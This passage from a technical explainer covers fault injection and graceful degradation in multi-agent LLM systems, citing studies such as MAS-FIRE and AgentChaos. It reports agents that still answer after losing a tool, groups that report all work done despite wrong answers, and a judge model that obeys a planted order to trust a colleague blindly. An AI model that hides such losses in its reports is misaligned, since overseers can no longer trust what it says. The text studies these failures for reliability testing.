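A monitoring program regularly tests whether the remote model responds. After three failures in a row, each with a five-second timeout, it switches the system to level 1. The whole process takes less than a minute. One successful call restores level 0. The system also refuses unclear commands, returning an error message without moving the telescope.

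This rule makes returning easier than stepping down, the opposite of the invoice ladder. It suits the telescope because separate software and hardware check every command against physical limits, so a wrong switch wastes observing time but should not damage the instrument. But with an intermittent connection, the system could switch levels repeatedly.

Tong and colleagues had not yet benchmarked the on-site model against the remote one because the station lacked the graphics hardware. This comparison matters more than it would for an ordinary backup because they plan to disconnect the telescope from outside networks in regular operation and rely entirely on the on-site model. Most of their validation used archived data, and they had not tested extreme weather conditions.

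They say the system never becomes less capable than the old scheduler. That is plausible during an outage, provided the switch works. It is less certain when the model makes bad judgements, because the monitoring program tests only whether the model answers, and the safety checks would let through a permitted but pointless observation.

### Answers that hide a loss

A conventional program that loses its database usually returns an error, but an agent that loses a tool or another agent it works with can still write an answer. *AgentCheck* (2026) injected faults into the tools of five agent set-ups. The agents passed 9.2 of ten tests on average when the tool call itself failed, but fewer than five when the tool returned bad data.

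Partial loss can also be harder to detect than total loss in messages between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, every failure that followed a lost message at the final handover gave an immediate signal, but when only part of the content was missing, 76.2% of the failures gave none. In one run, the reviewing agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer happened to be right, but the researchers counted the run as a failure because nothing supported the answer.

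*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes flipping individual bits in a model's stored numbers, as faulty hardware might. Some faults produced gibberish or endless text. After others, Qwen3.6-27B still wrote fluently and formatted its actions correctly, but the actions were wrong.

The company therefore has to measure a loss from outside the agents. Ordinary code can mix invoices with known verdicts into the daily work and hold back any payment for them. It can also record which tools the agents used for each verdict. If the record of earlier payments was unreachable all morning and the agents still approved invoices at the usual rate, they approved them without checking for duplicates.

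### Causing faults on purpose

A degradation ladder that nobody has tested may not work when it is needed. Fault injection means causing faults deliberately to see how a system responds, since waiting for rare ones takes too long. Chaos engineering, the practice of injecting faults into running services, grew out of a set of tools at Netflix, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026). One of these tools, Chaos Monkey, shut down servers at random. *MA-Mesh* (2026) applies the idea to agents by terminating some of them mid-task and corrupting messages that agents pass on.

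A language model's output varies from run to run, so when a task fails after an injected fault, the fault may not be the cause. A test therefore needs matching runs without a fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) pairs faulty and fault-free runs on the same input, with ten types of fault and 275 runs. The timing of faults should also be repeatable. The injection program in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) sits between the agent and its tools and generates faults from a fixed random seed, so other agents can be tested on the same schedule of faults.

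AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* gives similar advice and recommends running such experiments at least once a month. For each scenario, the operators should write down beforehand which fallback should start, how much loss is acceptable and how long recovery may take. The company could run these tests on a copy of its system with a simulated bank.

### Fifteen faults in three designs

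Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault at three places in a group of agents:

| Place | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Blurred roles, orders to trust a colleague blindly, contradictory tasks, vague tasks |
| An agent's output, before anyone reads it | Impossible plans, missing details, invented facts, lost memory, overlong context, wrong tool, wrong values for a tool, wrong format for a tool |
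| Message delivery | Messages that loop back to the sender, repeated messages, messages to the wrong agents |

For invented facts and other faults of meaning, GPT-5 mini rewrote the output so that it still read well.

The experiments covered three existing systems. MetaGPT writes code in a pipeline, where each agent works on the previous one's output, and keeps all messages in a shared pool. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judging agent sends wrong answers back for correction. In Camel, two agents converse as they shop on a simulated website. Each system ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3. The robustness score is the share of tasks a system solves without a fault that it still solves with one. Ranges in the table cover the two models:

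| Fault | Held up better | Held up worse |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible plan | Table-Critic, above 89% | MetaGPT, 44–56% |
| Missing details | MetaGPT, above 90% | Camel, about 67% |
| Blurred role | Table-Critic, 79–91% | MetaGPT, 24–32% |
| Contradictory or vague task | Table-Critic, 17–41% | MetaGPT, at most 14% |

Bad plans stopped MetaGPT's pipeline, but Table-Critic's correction loop caught them. MetaGPT's shared message pool let later agents look up details missing from an earlier message. MetaGPT also scored above 93% on faults in message delivery, because ordinary code discarded repeated and looping messages before an agent read them. Jia and colleagues could not inject these faults into the other two systems, which have no comparable way of passing messages.

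A stronger model can be less safe if it follows a harmful instruction more reliably. To test blind trust, the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept a colleague's output without checking it, then planted errors in that output. The score fell to 6% with GPT-5, which followed the instruction, but was 71% with DeepSeek-V3, which often ignored it. A less obedient model might also ignore good instructions, so it is safer to put the essential check in code that no prompt can switch off.

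The comparison of designs is somewhat uncertain. Each system worked on its own kind of task, so a difference between MetaGPT and Table-Critic may partly reflect the difference between writing code and reading tables. Jia and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, and some tasks would have failed on a second run even without a fault. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks to begin with.

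### Damaged replies from the model

*Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, by Gou Tan and colleagues, presents AgentChaos, a tool that interferes with the replies an agent receives from its model provider without changing the agent's own code. The tool can replace a reply with a server error, delay it, empty it, cut it to 30% of its length, garble its characters or return it in the wrong format. It can do this once, on the first three calls, on a random 30% of calls or on every call.

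The researchers measured how many percentage points of accuracy five agent systems lost, averaged over the fault settings. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model:

| System | Design | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline | 48.6 |
| MAD | Debate | 24.2 |
| AutoGen | Conversation between a coder and a program that runs the code | 19.4 |
| EvoMAC | Repeated revision | 18.5 |

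In the figures on the tool's web page, the pipeline lost the most with all four models, but EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with the other three. The page's claim that the ranking of designs is identical across models is therefore only partly correct. The MAS-FIRE results also show that pipelines are fragile, as expected when every later step depends on the damaged one. A single early fault lowered a pipeline's accuracy by up to 84%, according to AgentChaos.

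Truncation did the most damage, though other faults were more severe. Systems usually noticed server errors and retried, but a truncated reply looked complete and passed to the next agent. The diagnostic methods the researchers tried identified truncation in only 4.3% of cases, and a circuit breaker that counts errors would also miss it.

### A slope, a cliff and a silent drop

A single test result gives little information about degradation. MeshHeal's 83.9% accuracy with two weakened agents out of six, for example, covers only one number of faults. To measure degradation, the experimenter repeats the same set of tasks, which have known answers, with 0, 1, 2 and more injected faults, and plots the share of right answers against the number of faults. The plot should also show the success rate that the group itself reports.

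Suppose seven agents always answer correctly when healthy. In one design, all seven vote on every invoice. In the other, each handles a seventh of the invoices. Faulty agents either crash or give matching wrong answers, and the vote column assumes they give wrong answers.

| Faulty agents | Right answers with a vote | Right answers with split work | Split work reported as done, after crashes | Split work reported as done, after wrong answers |
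|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 43% | 43% | 100% |

When work is split among agents, each fault does about as much damage as the last, so operators can see trouble coming and predict the effect of the next fault. The vote, however, masks three faults perfectly and fails at the fourth. Output quality doesn't drop before that point, so operators have to count the healthy members to know how close the group is to failing. Jo and Park's evaluators behaved this way when they withstood six colluders and failed with seven.

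A silent drop appears as a gap between the lines for reported and actual results. When work is split among agents, wrong answers lose as much of it as crashes do, but the group still reports that everything is done. An operator who sees only the group's reports can't see the decline, whether it is gradual or sudden.

Each point on the curve also needs enough tasks. With 100 test invoices and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a small difference between two points on the curve may be due to chance.

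### Faults that arrive together

Experimenters usually damage one part at a time, or several parts independently. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a flat group succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with about 3% for a chain and a hierarchy. The flat group did better because a second route carried the same evidence to the deciding agent, and the researchers had placed the fault where it could not affect that route. In a follow-up, recovery failed when the same fault hit every route.

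Shared faults matter most for designs that fail abruptly once too many agents are faulty. If each of the seven agents is faulty 5% of the time and the faults are independent, four or more are faulty at once about 0.02% of the time, so the vote almost never fails. If instead a bad model update makes all seven faulty together 1% of the time, and independent faults make up the rest of each agent's 5%, the vote fails about 1% of the time, roughly 50 times as often. Agents that split the work deliver 95% of the right answers on average in both cases.

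A useful test therefore also injects a single fault that affects every agent. The company could switch all of its agents to a weaker model at once, feed them the same damaged file from the invoice converter, or cut off a whole site. It should then check that the system steps down the ladder, even if the agents report that every invoice matched.
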